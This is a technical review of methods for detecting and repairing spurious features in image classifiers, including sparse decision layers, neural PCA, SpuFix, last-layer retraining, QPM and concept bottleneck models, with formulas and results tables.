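The new method had a considerable advantage because its concepts included attributes that defined the weak groups, such as the background behind each bird. Someone facing an unknown fault would not have such a list. The measure is also lenient because it uses only the best match for each known group and ignores any meaningless groups that a method produces. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), researchers rely on precision because a method may split one true group or merge two, so any measure of how many it found depends on the rule for matching them.

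In the bird dataset, a water background does not by itself explain why the model mistakes land birds for water birds, though researchers usually blame it. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, Konforti and colleagues found that it had also misclassified the bird as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In other groups, the model identified every important concept but still gave the wrong answer because that combination was rare in training. An engineer could look for these two kinds of error in a sparse layer by grouping errors by their feature scores and checking whether each group's top feature matches its photographs.

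Tracing error groups to features could also show how many separate faults a model has. *HiBug2* (2025) fixed one error group and found that performance improved on other groups that shared some of its tags. Twenty error groups may therefore come from only a few faults.

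## Finding the same faults from a dense layer

An engineer can also leave the dense layer unchanged, rank what it uses and inspect only the top of the ranking. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the results depend on the ranking criterion. Barlow ranks features by how well they predict the model's errors, Salient ImageNet ranks them by their average contribution to a class, and neural PCA looks for combinations of features that vary together. All three take their features from a robust network, even when the network being debugged is a standard one.

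### Starting from the errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) introduced Barlow. The engineer runs the suspect model on a set of images and records which ones it gets wrong, while a separate robust network turns the same images into features. Barlow keeps the features with the most mutual information with failure, meaning those whose activations are most informative about whether the model made a mistake. It then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about activations, and searches for branches where errors concentrate. For the goldfish network, one branch might contain images of lemons with a water activation above 1.0. If the model fails on 40% of those and 5% of other lemon images, the branch is well worth investigating.

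Barlow works on standard models, because only the features have to come from a robust one. But it needs errors to analyze, and Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet* that a model can classify every image correctly because of a spurious feature. If every goldfish in the data is in a tank, relying on the water causes no mistakes, so Barlow can't detect the problem.

### Ranking by average contribution

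Singla and Feizi therefore ignore errors. They take the training images that a robust ResNet-50 assigns to class *k*, average each feature's activation over them, and multiply the average by the feature's weight:

$$\text{importance}_{kj} = W_{kj}\,\bar f_{kj}$$

Ranking features by their average contribution to the class accounts for how active each feature usually is, which ranking by weight alone does not.

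For each class, online workers judged the five features with the highest importance. For each feature, they saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and "feature attacks", copies of the images altered to strengthen the pattern. A second panel showed a definition of the class and sample photographs. Five workers decided by majority vote whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

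The first round covered 232 classes, including those that ImageNet models classify best and worst. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, one feature seems to respond to mountains, which are part of the object in "volcano" images but only background in "marmot" images.

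Singla and Feizi also used the heatmaps to test other networks, adding noise to the part of each image that a feature highlights and measuring how far accuracy fell. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any part of the duck itself lowered it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, however, noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much overall as noise on the objects. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks hardly distinguish between the two. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, are less convinced, because the noise test doesn't show whether any of these features could make a network predict a class on its own.

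In the 2023 study of concept bottleneck models, the five features that contributed most accounted for only a few percent of a dense layer's decision. A class with no spurious feature among its top five may therefore still have one lower in the ranking.

### Directions instead of single features

Ranking features by their average contribution can obscure a cue that appears in only some of the images. Bird feeders are visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and another 15% show part of one. If a feature adds 3.0 to the score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, its average contribution is 0.45, so it ranks below a feature that adds 0.5 in every image.

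Near-duplicate features are another problem. For "badger", three of the five features that Singla and Feizi's method selects have exactly the same five top images, so workers judge one pattern three times instead of seeing other patterns. An elastic net with an almost pure L1 penalty tends to keep one such feature and drop its duplicates. Neural PCA, the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, instead merges them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

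The method begins with the contributions to one class. For image *x* and class *k*, let $c(x)$ be the list of all the contributions:

$$c_j(x) = W_{kj}\, f_j(x)$$

It averages these lists over the class's training images to get $\bar c$, then computes how the contributions vary together:

$$C = \sum_{x}\big(c(x)-\bar c\big)\big(c(x)-\bar c\big)^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The images vary most along the first, and each later direction captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Direction *l* adds the following amount to the score:

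$$q_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l\cdot\big(c(x)-\bar c\big)$$

The whole score is then a sum over directions, plus a part that is the same for every image:

$$s_k(x) = \sum_l q_l(x) + \sum_j \bar c_j + b_k$$

This step loses nothing because it only regroups the terms of the original sum. Suppose a larger goldfish network has separate features for water and glass, which usually occur together. One direction has the value 0.8 for water, 0.6 for glass and zero for everything else. In a photograph of a tank, water contributes 0.8 more than it does in the average goldfish image, and glass contributes 0.6 more. The dot product is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.0, and the direction's values sum to 1.4, so the direction adds 1.0 × 1.4 = 1.4 to the score. This equals the sum of the two extra contributions, but a person has one item to inspect, the tank, instead of two.

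With 2,048 features, each class has 2,048 directions, so Neuhaus and colleagues selected the 128 with the most variation. For each, they synthesized an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise $q_l$. They then kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If an image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently predicts "hummingbird", the direction is probably a serious fault. This step requires a robust network, because a standard one would produce meaningless noise.

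A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten directions for each class, looking at a synthesized image, five training images and heatmaps for each direction. A direction counted as spurious only if the synthesized image mainly showed something other than the object, the training images consistently contained that other thing, and the heatmaps highlighted it. Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 directions as spurious, and 322 of them, in 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

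These are fewer than the 630 features in Salient ImageNet, but the criteria were stricter and the networks differed. Neuhaus and colleagues also ran neural PCA on Singla and Feizi's own network, which is a fairer comparison. Its top five directions showed more varied patterns than the top five features, and for "hummingbird" they included the feeder, which none of those features showed. For "groom", four of the features showed nearly the same thing, yet workers had labelled three of them spurious and one legitimate. Neural PCA found separate directions for the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

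Neural PCA's formulas imply that it, too, can miss some cues. If a cue is equally strong in every image of a class, as a hospital tag on every X-ray of that class might be, it belongs to the average $\bar c$ and not to any direction. Ranking by average contribution would be more likely to catch such a cue, so the two methods complement each other.

### Photographs of a feeder without a bird

Neuhaus and colleagues also count a spurious feature as harmful only if it triggers the class on its own, as in *Spawrious*. This is a stricter test than whether a pattern belongs to the object or its surroundings. They check it with real photographs, which don't have the seams or mismatched lighting of the fences and water that Wong and colleagues pasted in for their experiments.

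To find photographs, they sorted nine million OpenImages images by $q_l$. They looked through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, and kept those that did not show the object but that three standard networks also assigned to it. For "hummingbird", many of the results were red flowers, so they added photographs of feeders from Flickr. All four networks labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", and also feeders with bees on them, even though "bee" is another ImageNet class. Graffiti triggered the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala".

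Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the feeder fault, because the feeder appears in ImageNet's training photographs only with hummingbirds. Other faults do lower accuracy. For example, jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the networks label many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from 100 of the spurious features, with 75 photographs for each. Two people confirmed that every photograph showed the spurious feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. The score for a class is an AUC, the chance that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. A sound network should score 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.279 on "flagpole", so it usually gave the class a higher probability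 for a flag without a pole than for a real flagpole.

A network can score well on a class and still have a fault. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern network, scored 0.93 on "quill", but it labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as "quill". It was only slightly more confident when a quill was present.

The test set also doesn't measure how often a feeder would fool a network in use, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose photographs that had already fooled at least two networks. As a check, they collected ten photographs each for "hummingbird", "gondola" and "flagpole" without using any network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 gave the spurious answer for 21 of the 30. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that these faults are common in the robust network.

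### Subtracting the spurious direction

Once someone has marked a direction as spurious, its effect is easy to remove. SpuFix, the repair that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts whatever the spurious directions add to the score:

$$s_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = s_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\big(q_l(x),\,0\big)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of directions marked as spurious for class *k*. In the tank example, SpuFix subtracts 1.4 from the score for "goldfish". SpuFix requires no retraining and no new labels, but it limits a cue's influence without removing it completely, because $q_l$ measures the difference from the class average. If an image has an average amount of water and glass, SpuFix subtracts nothing from its score.

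It can also repair other networks. For each spurious direction, it finds the matching direction in the other network by going through the class's training images and weighting each one by $q_l$ from the robust network:

$$b_l \;\propto\; \sum_x \big(\tilde c(x) - \bar{\tilde c}\,\big)\, q_l(x)$$

where $\tilde c(x)$ lists the other network's contributions. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet.

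| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, pre-trained on several datasets | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

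The repair works well on the network in which Neuhaus and colleagues found the directions. Its AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and spurious answers fell from 21 to 7 in the check with 30 unfiltered photographs. Some of the lost accuracy may be welcome, because the network had correctly labelled a few test images in which the object was not visible. The gains are small on standard networks, and training on more data helped more. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, and networks pre-trained on it generally score higher even without SpuFix.

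### Retraining the layer on balanced data

The best-known way to repair a decision layer replaces its weights without examining them for faults. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces this method as deep feature reweighting, which freezes the feature extractor, discards the final layer and fits a new one on data in which the spurious correlation no longer holds.

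Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. A network trained on them relies on the background but also learns what the birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training on a version with no mismatched birds. The network's accuracy on its worst group of test images was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned features for the birds, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

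For the new layer, they used held-out images with equal numbers from every combination of bird and background. They tested the same procedure on three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue. CivilComments contains the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had people rate, and the misleading cue is the mention of identity groups.

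| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, retrained | Average, original | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues' method is almost the same as fitting a sparse decision layer, since both freeze the extractor and fit a linear layer with an L1 penalty. Wong and colleagues fit that layer on the original training images, in which snorkels still come with water, so it can reveal the link between them. Kirichenko and colleagues instead use images in which the background doesn't predict the class, so using it doesn't improve the new layer's predictions.

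The method's main limitation is that it needs balanced data. Someone must already know that the background matters and label enough images to even out the groups. To repair "hummingbird", an engineer would need images of hummingbirds without feeders and feeders without hummingbirds, and likewise for every other fault. SpuFix needs neither kind of image, but someone must still recognize the spurious direction. Last-layer retraining therefore can't replace a search for faults, though it is a natural next step after one.

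Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why retraining sometimes helps even without deliberately balanced groups. They found that it helped when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Variants that seem to work without group labels improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the network gets wrong. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that retraining might produce a better layer because features of unseen images are less tightly clustered by class than features of training images.

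Hill and colleagues' finding gives little reason to expect that refitting alone makes a network rely less on backgrounds. Annotators judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious, and one possible explanation is that the elastic net favours features of the object. The finding weakens that explanation, because Wong and colleagues refitted the layer on data with the same balance as before. However, Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, so a strong L1 penalty might behave differently.

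Retraining the last layer also fails when a single feature mixes the object with the spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this method on images of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches into malignant images.

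| Test images | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network detects far more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Its very high accuracy on malignant images with patches is suspicious, because it may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. The retrained layer was also sparse, with 96% of its weights at zero on average. That leaves about 80 features, few enough to inspect. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches. But Le and colleagues found that some of the features the layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Changing the layer's weights cannot separate the two signals within such a feature.

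*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces much of this mixing to the step in which the network averages each grid of activations into one number. Chew and Wang used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of an object, where the digit was the spurious cue. Individual positions in a grid often responded to only the digit or only the object, but the average combined them. They swapped one half of the image at a time and measured how much of the change in the output came from the object. The object's share was 70% in the original network and 82% after last-layer retraining. It rose to 95% when they replaced the plain average with a learned weighting of positions and trained that weighting together with the final layer.

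Their method beat last-layer retraining by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on the rare groups in six datasets. It had no clear advantage on coloured digits, where the cue and the object occupy the same pixels. Sparse decision layers use the same averaged features, so a person inspecting one sees the same mixtures of cue and object.

Researchers still use last-layer retraining as a baseline. *$A^2$* (2026) compares its method with last-layer retraining on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Its method takes the opposite approach and keeps the spurious cue out of the input, so the cue never reaches the features.

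### Two objections to the sparse layer

Singla and Feizi make two criticisms of the sparse-layer method, and the first is wrong as stated. They say the method cannot analyse the failures of standard networks, which are more accurate and more widely used than robust ones, and Singla and colleagues repeat this in their 2022 paper. But Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to standard networks as well as robust ones, and their study of features shared between two classes used a standard ResNet-50.

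A weaker version of the criticism is correct. The two studies that showed synthesized images to people used a robust network, so there is no evidence that people can use a standard network's sparse layer to predict its choices or see which feature caused its mistakes.

The tools that start from a dense layer depend more heavily on robust networks, because they take their features from one and then check whether other networks share the faults. This check is needed because Singla and colleagues found that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, so a robust network may have faults that are weak or absent in the standard one. The robust ResNet-50 also does worse on Spurious ImageNet, scoring 0.630 compared with 0.851 for the standard one. But Neuhaus and colleagues used the robust network's own directions to pick the photographs, which probably lowers its score.

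The second criticism, that annotators saw no highlighted region, is fair. Even photographs from two different classes, such as snorkels and goldfish, may share blue tones and reflections as well as water. An engineer can easily remedy this by adding heatmaps to a sparse layer's features too, though a heatmap is not always enough. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the feature attack shows that the feature responds to wires.

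One method for vision transformers needs neither a robust network nor a reading of the final layer. These networks cut an image into small patches, 196 in the usual case, and can run with some of them missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one patch at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average effect of patches outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of those inside:

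$$\text{spuriosity} = \frac{\text{average effect outside the box}}{\text{average effect inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 means that, per patch, the surroundings matter more than the object. Common causes included watermarks and background artefacts. The method examines the network in use directly, but it needs a bounding box for every image and one run of the network per patch. It also treats everything inside the box as legitimate, so it would miss ink drawn on a skin lesion.

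### Sparse and dense methods compared

The table sets the sparse layer beside the three tools that search from a dense one. The figures are for ImageNet.

| | Sparse layer | Barlow | Salient ImageNet | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items to inspect | 20–30 features per class | Features that best predict errors | 5 features per class | 10 directions per class |
| Labour | Five workers for each of 1,000 sampled class pairs | People interpret the features in high-error branches | Five workers for each of 5,000 features | About 13 hours for one researcher, plus a second check |
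| Robust network needed | Only for clear synthesized images | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the synthesized images |
| Accuracy lost | 1.8 points if the sparse standard model replaces the original | None | None | None for the search; 0.6 points with SpuFix on the robust network |
| What the engineer examines | The original features with a refitted layer | The original's errors, through a robust network's features | A robust network, followed by noise tests on others | A robust network, followed by photograph tests on others |

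Labour is probably not the deciding factor. A researcher working at the neural PCA study's pace of 4.5 seconds per item could review 25 features for each of 1,000 classes in about 31 hours. It might take less time, because the same feature appears in the lists for several classes.

The main objection to sparse layers, that they debug a different model from the one in use, also applies to the dense-layer tools. A sparse layer keeps the original network's features and changes only the weights, whereas Salient ImageNet and neural PCA begin with a network that has different features and different weights. But these two tools then test standard networks far more systematically than Wong and colleagues did with their pasted patterns.

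None of these papers compares how many faults a sparse layer and a dense-layer tool find on the same network. Neuhaus and colleagues cite the sparse-layer method but compare neural PCA only with Salient ImageNet. A first comparison would take little work, because Wong and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 3, as did Singla and Feizi. Someone could fit a sparse layer to Singla and Feizi's network and count how many of the 630 spurious features keep a nonzero weight for the relevant class.

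A second test would be to run a standard ResNet-50 on Spurious ImageNet, once with its dense layer and once with a sparse one. This would show whether the sparse model relies less on surroundings, which the annotators' judgments could not show.

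## Changing the features that the sparse layer reads

Wong and colleagues did not change the feature extractor, so their sparse layer inherits its faults. Some features respond to several unrelated things, some nearly duplicate others, and some mix the object with its background in a way that no choice of weights can undo. Later researchers changed the features by retraining them to suit a sparse layer, replacing them with named concepts, or splitting them into a larger set of features that are rarely active.

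If the features change, a fault found in the sparse model is weaker evidence about the original network and may apply only to the new model. These methods therefore mostly suit engineers who intend to deploy the sparse model itself.

### Five features per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues call the network that they retrained in *Take 5* to use five features per class the SLDD-Model, for "sparse low-dimensional decision". Their method begins with a dense network, trained with an extra loss that pushes features to respond to different parts of the image:

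$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{p}\max_j \hat s_j(p)$$

Here $\hat s_j(p)$ is high where feature *j* responds most strongly, and the whole map counts for more if the feature is active and has a large weight for the predicted class. If two equally important features peak at the same position *p*, only one of them adds to the sum there, so the loss is lower when they peak in different places and both contribute.

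Next, a modified glm-saga picks 50 of the 2,048 features, one at a time, and the ordinary version fits a layer that uses, on average, at most five of them per class. The researchers then freeze that layer and retrain the extractor beneath it. On ImageNet, they skipped the first stage and started from a pretrained network. Accuracy rose from 44.8% before retraining to 72.8% after.

The limit of 50 features in total matters as much as the limit of five per class. If every class could have its own features, the network could turn each one into a detector for that class, and the explanation would be that the network recognizes a goldfish because its goldfish feature is active. This can happen even without retraining. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that glm-saga reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with an average of only 1.1 features per class when using PyTorch's newer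 ResNet-50 weights, whose features are already specific to particular classes. A low number of features per class therefore doesn't guarantee an informative layer. With 50 features and five per class, each feature has to serve an average of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

QPM, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, keeps this design but changes how the layer is chosen. Every weight is 0 or 1, every class has exactly five features, and there is no bias, so a class's score is the plain sum of five activations. A solver selects the 50 features and assigns them to classes at the same time, by maximizing

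$$Z = \sum_{k,j} a_{kj}\,w_{kj}\,s_j \;-\; \sum_{i,j} s_i\,r_{ij}\,s_j \;+\; \sum_j b_j\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the solver selects feature *j*, and $w_{kj}$ is 1 if class *k* uses it. The first term rewards features that correlate with their classes across the training images ($a_{kj}$). The second penalizes pairs of features that correlate with the same classes ($r_{ij}$), which discourages the near-duplicates that an elastic net chooses between almost arbitrarily. The third gives each feature a bonus $b_j$ that the engineer can set. By default, it favours features that respond to a small part of the image. A further rule stops any two classes from having the same five features.

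For ImageNet, the solver took about 11 hours on a server processor, and retraining took another 60 hours. The solver finds an approximate answer. On a dataset of 200 bird species, three days of extra computation improved *Z* by only 0.5% and did not make the network more accurate.

| Model | Features in the layer | Features per class | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% | 86.6% |
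| glm-saga on fixed features | 1,627 (ImageNet), 809 (birds) | 5 | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 72.7% | 84.5% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 74.2% | 85.1% |

### Errors that the layer predicts

Binary weights make it easy to compare two classes. In one QPM network, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features, which cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$s_{\text{Rottweiler}} - s_{\text{Doberman}} = f_a - f_b$$

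The remaining two features, *a* and *b*, both respond to the dog's head, so an engineer can tell, before seeing any errors, that the network is likely to confuse the breeds when the head is hidden or at an odd angle. Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs in which it does. Another network tells bronzed cowbirds from shiny cowbirds by the bronzed cowbird's red eye, and can confuse them when the eye isn't visible. The features also helped to explain an apparent error on a photograph labelled "Rottweiler". They matched a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, which the photograph probably shows.

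These are selected examples, and the paper does not count how many errors the explanations predict. The examples also involve legitimate features, since a bird's eye is part of the bird.

### Birds on the wrong background

TravelingBirds is a more direct test of spurious correlations. Each species appears against one kind of scene in the training images but against random scenes in the test images, so a network that has learned the scenes will fail. The table compares the results with those of networks trained and tested on the original photographs.

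| Model | Original photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 33.8% |
| glm-saga on fixed features | 75.0% | 35.6% |
| SLDD-Model | 82.2% | 62.6% |
| QPM | 82.9% | 64.7% |
| QPM, steered towards central features | 82.4% | 68.9% |

Fitting a sparse layer to fixed features made almost no difference on random backgrounds. The judgments of Wong and colleagues' annotators did not settle whether a sparse model relies less on surroundings than a dense one. Here, the sparse model with five features per class relied on them hardly less than the dense one. This agrees with Hill and colleagues' finding that refitting the last layer does not help when the new data have the same balance as the old.

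Retraining the features nearly doubled the accuracy, but it is unclear which part of the method caused the improvement. Unlike the dense model, the retrained models have an extra loss, a small set of shared features and additional training. Sharing may be the main reason. Each feature is shared by 20 species on average, and a scene in this dataset helps to identify only one species, so a feature that detected a single scene would be of little use to the other 19. If sharing is the main reason, the method would help less with a background that many classes have in common, such as water behind water birds.

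The gain also depends on the type of network. When the researchers cropped the photographs closely around the birds, QPM raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on random backgrounds from 59.5% to 75.7%. With two sizes of Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.0% in one and fell from 60.1% to 59.3% in the other.

An engineer who notices that features respond to the background can change the bonus $b_j$ to favour features that peak far from the edge of the image. This raised accuracy by 4.2 points on random backgrounds and lowered it by half a point on the original photographs (last row of the table). It works because photographers usually put the bird near the middle. The change would not remove a cue right beside the object, such as ink next to a skin lesion.

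Retrained features can still have several meanings. Among images of the two cowbirds, the red-eye feature rises by almost four times its average activation when the eye is visible. Across all 200 species, the feature's link to eye visibility is much weaker, because the feature also responds to other things in less similar birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a feature may have one meaning among similar classes and other meanings elsewhere, though they illustrate this with only one feature. An engineer might have to interpret the same feature separately for different groups of classes, which would reduce the benefit of having only 50 features.

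### A sparse layer on a foundation model

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, apply the same selection to DINOv2, a large general-purpose image feature extractor trained on unlabelled images. They leave DINOv2 unchanged and train a small network on top of it. DINOv2 outputs a list of 768 numbers for each patch of an image and another that summarizes the whole image. The small network uses only the patch lists, which it turns into 512 feature maps. The solver selects 50 of these maps and assigns five to each class. During retraining, an L1 penalty on the maps discourages scattered activations in the background.

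The resulting model classified 88.3% of the bird photographs correctly, compared with 87.9% for a dense layer on DINOv2's summary and 78.1% for the small network before the solver made it sparse. A version with four features per class, out of 40, did equally well. DINOv2's developers scored higher with a more elaborate dense layer, but sparsity still reduced accuracy little or not at all here.

For debugging, the main evidence is where the features respond. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much of the activation behind each prediction fell on the bird or just outside its outline. The share was 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 42.6% for the dense layer on the summary. But a high score doesn't prove that a network uses the bird to classify the image, because a variant of DINO-QPM that classified birds from the summary scored 99.2% even though its maps had no direct connection to its answers.

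A second reason for doubt is that DINOv2 exchanges information between patches before it outputs anything, so a patch on the bird may also carry information about the scenery. The researchers suspect that their method needs patches with some information about the whole image, since it was less accurate on two versions of the network whose patches seemed to contain less. Testing DINO-QPM on images with random backgrounds would show whether the scenery still affects its predictions.

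The paper shows one photograph of a green kingfisher, misclassified by both models, which appears to have the wrong label. It also shows photographs of least flycatchers that the dense model classified correctly and DINO-QPM did not. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute these errors to DINO-QPM not using shortcuts, but they did not test this by changing the backgrounds. Birdwatchers also use habitat to identify birds, so some of the lost information may have been legitimate evidence of the species.

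### Concepts with names

Concept bottleneck models avoid the work of interpreting features by putting named concepts in front of the sparse layer. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* gets these concepts by prompting the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around the object and the broader categories it belongs to. It then removes concepts that are too long, too similar to one another or too close to a class name.

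Next, it learns a weighted sum of the network's deep features for each concept, so that the sum tracks CLIP's score for how well the concept fits an image. It drops concepts whose sums track CLIP's scores poorly. Finally, glm-saga fits a layer with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, the concept model reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 74.35% for an equally sparse layer on the original features and 76.13% for the dense layer. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it reached 43.68%, above the sparse layer on the original features (38.46%) but below the dense layer (48.56%).

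GPT-3 also lists an object's usual surroundings, so "water" could appear among the concepts for "goldfish", and an engineer could see that the model uses it. But a language model is unlikely to suggest the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. The model could still use the tag without having a concept for it, because the features for other concepts can carry information about it.

### Scores that carry more than their names

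Researchers call this information leakage. A concept's score is a weighted sum of deep features, and it may contain much more than the name suggests. Suppose that a network has features for water and fins, and someone adds two irrelevant concepts whose scores happen to be

$$\text{“loud music”} = \text{water} + \text{fins}, \qquad \text{“spicy”} = \text{water} - \text{fins}$$

Half the sum of the two scores is exactly the water feature, and half the difference is the fin feature. The final layer can therefore classify goldfish as well as before, but its explanation lists "loud music" and "spicy". (The example is artificial, but "loud music" really was one of the concepts in a Label-free model.)

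Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. Take any linear score with weights *w* on *d* deep features, and try to reproduce it from *k* concepts whose own weights are random numbers. The average squared error of the best reproduction is at most

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d \end{cases}$$

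where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 deep features, so 2,048 random concepts are enough to reproduce its scores perfectly. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a concept model's names are right.

The proof assumes that the final layer can combine all the concepts. If each class may use only five, the layer can no longer cancel out the parts of each mixture that it doesn't want. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

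$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{W_{kj}\neq 0\}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes. For a budget of five, they follow glm-saga's path until the average is close to five, then delete the smallest weights until the budget is met.

Their own model is also designed to make the scores match the names. A language model suggests concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects described in words, looks for them in the training images. Concepts it never finds are removed, and these should include "loud music". The model then learns to predict which concepts Grounding DINO found in each image. The table shows accuracy with five concepts per class. For comparison, the last row gives the accuracy of the dense layers from the Label-free paper, which used the same kinds of network.

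| Concepts | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.91% | 41.49% |
| Label-free | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 73.15% |
| None (dense layer) | 76.70% | 76.13% |

A tight budget limits leakage but does not prevent it. On ImageNet, random concepts do far worse than meaningful ones, as intended. On birds, however, random concepts reach 68.91% and beat the Label-free concepts by 15 points. This is probably because the underlying network had already learned to distinguish these species, so even an arbitrary mixture of its features contains a lot of information about them.

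A budget also makes short explanations more complete. On the bird data, the researchers removed all but each class's five largest weights. This changed 49.21% of predictions for the Label-free model without a budget, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which had few other weights to remove.

VLG-CBM has another source of leakage, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Grounding DINO searches each image only for the concepts suggested for that image's class. If a language model suggests "red tips" only for maracas, only images of maracas can have that label. A model trained on these labels may learn to detect maracas instead of red tips, in which case its "red tips" score would reveal the class.

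The paper's alternative, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network. A sparse autoencoder (explained below) splits the deep features into candidate concepts. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts both images and text, proposes a name for each candidate based on ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It then marks whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images, drawn from different classes and including many that barely resemble the concept's typical images. These labels train the concept layer, and glm-saga fits the final layer. The researchers don't feed the autoencoder's features directly into the final layer, because they regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a feature does.

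M-CBM limits how many concepts contribute to each decision, rather than how many weights are nonzero, using the measure described earlier. The goldfish class, for example, can then use some concepts for fish in bowls and others for fish in ponds, while each explanation stays short. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier concept models with equally short explanations.

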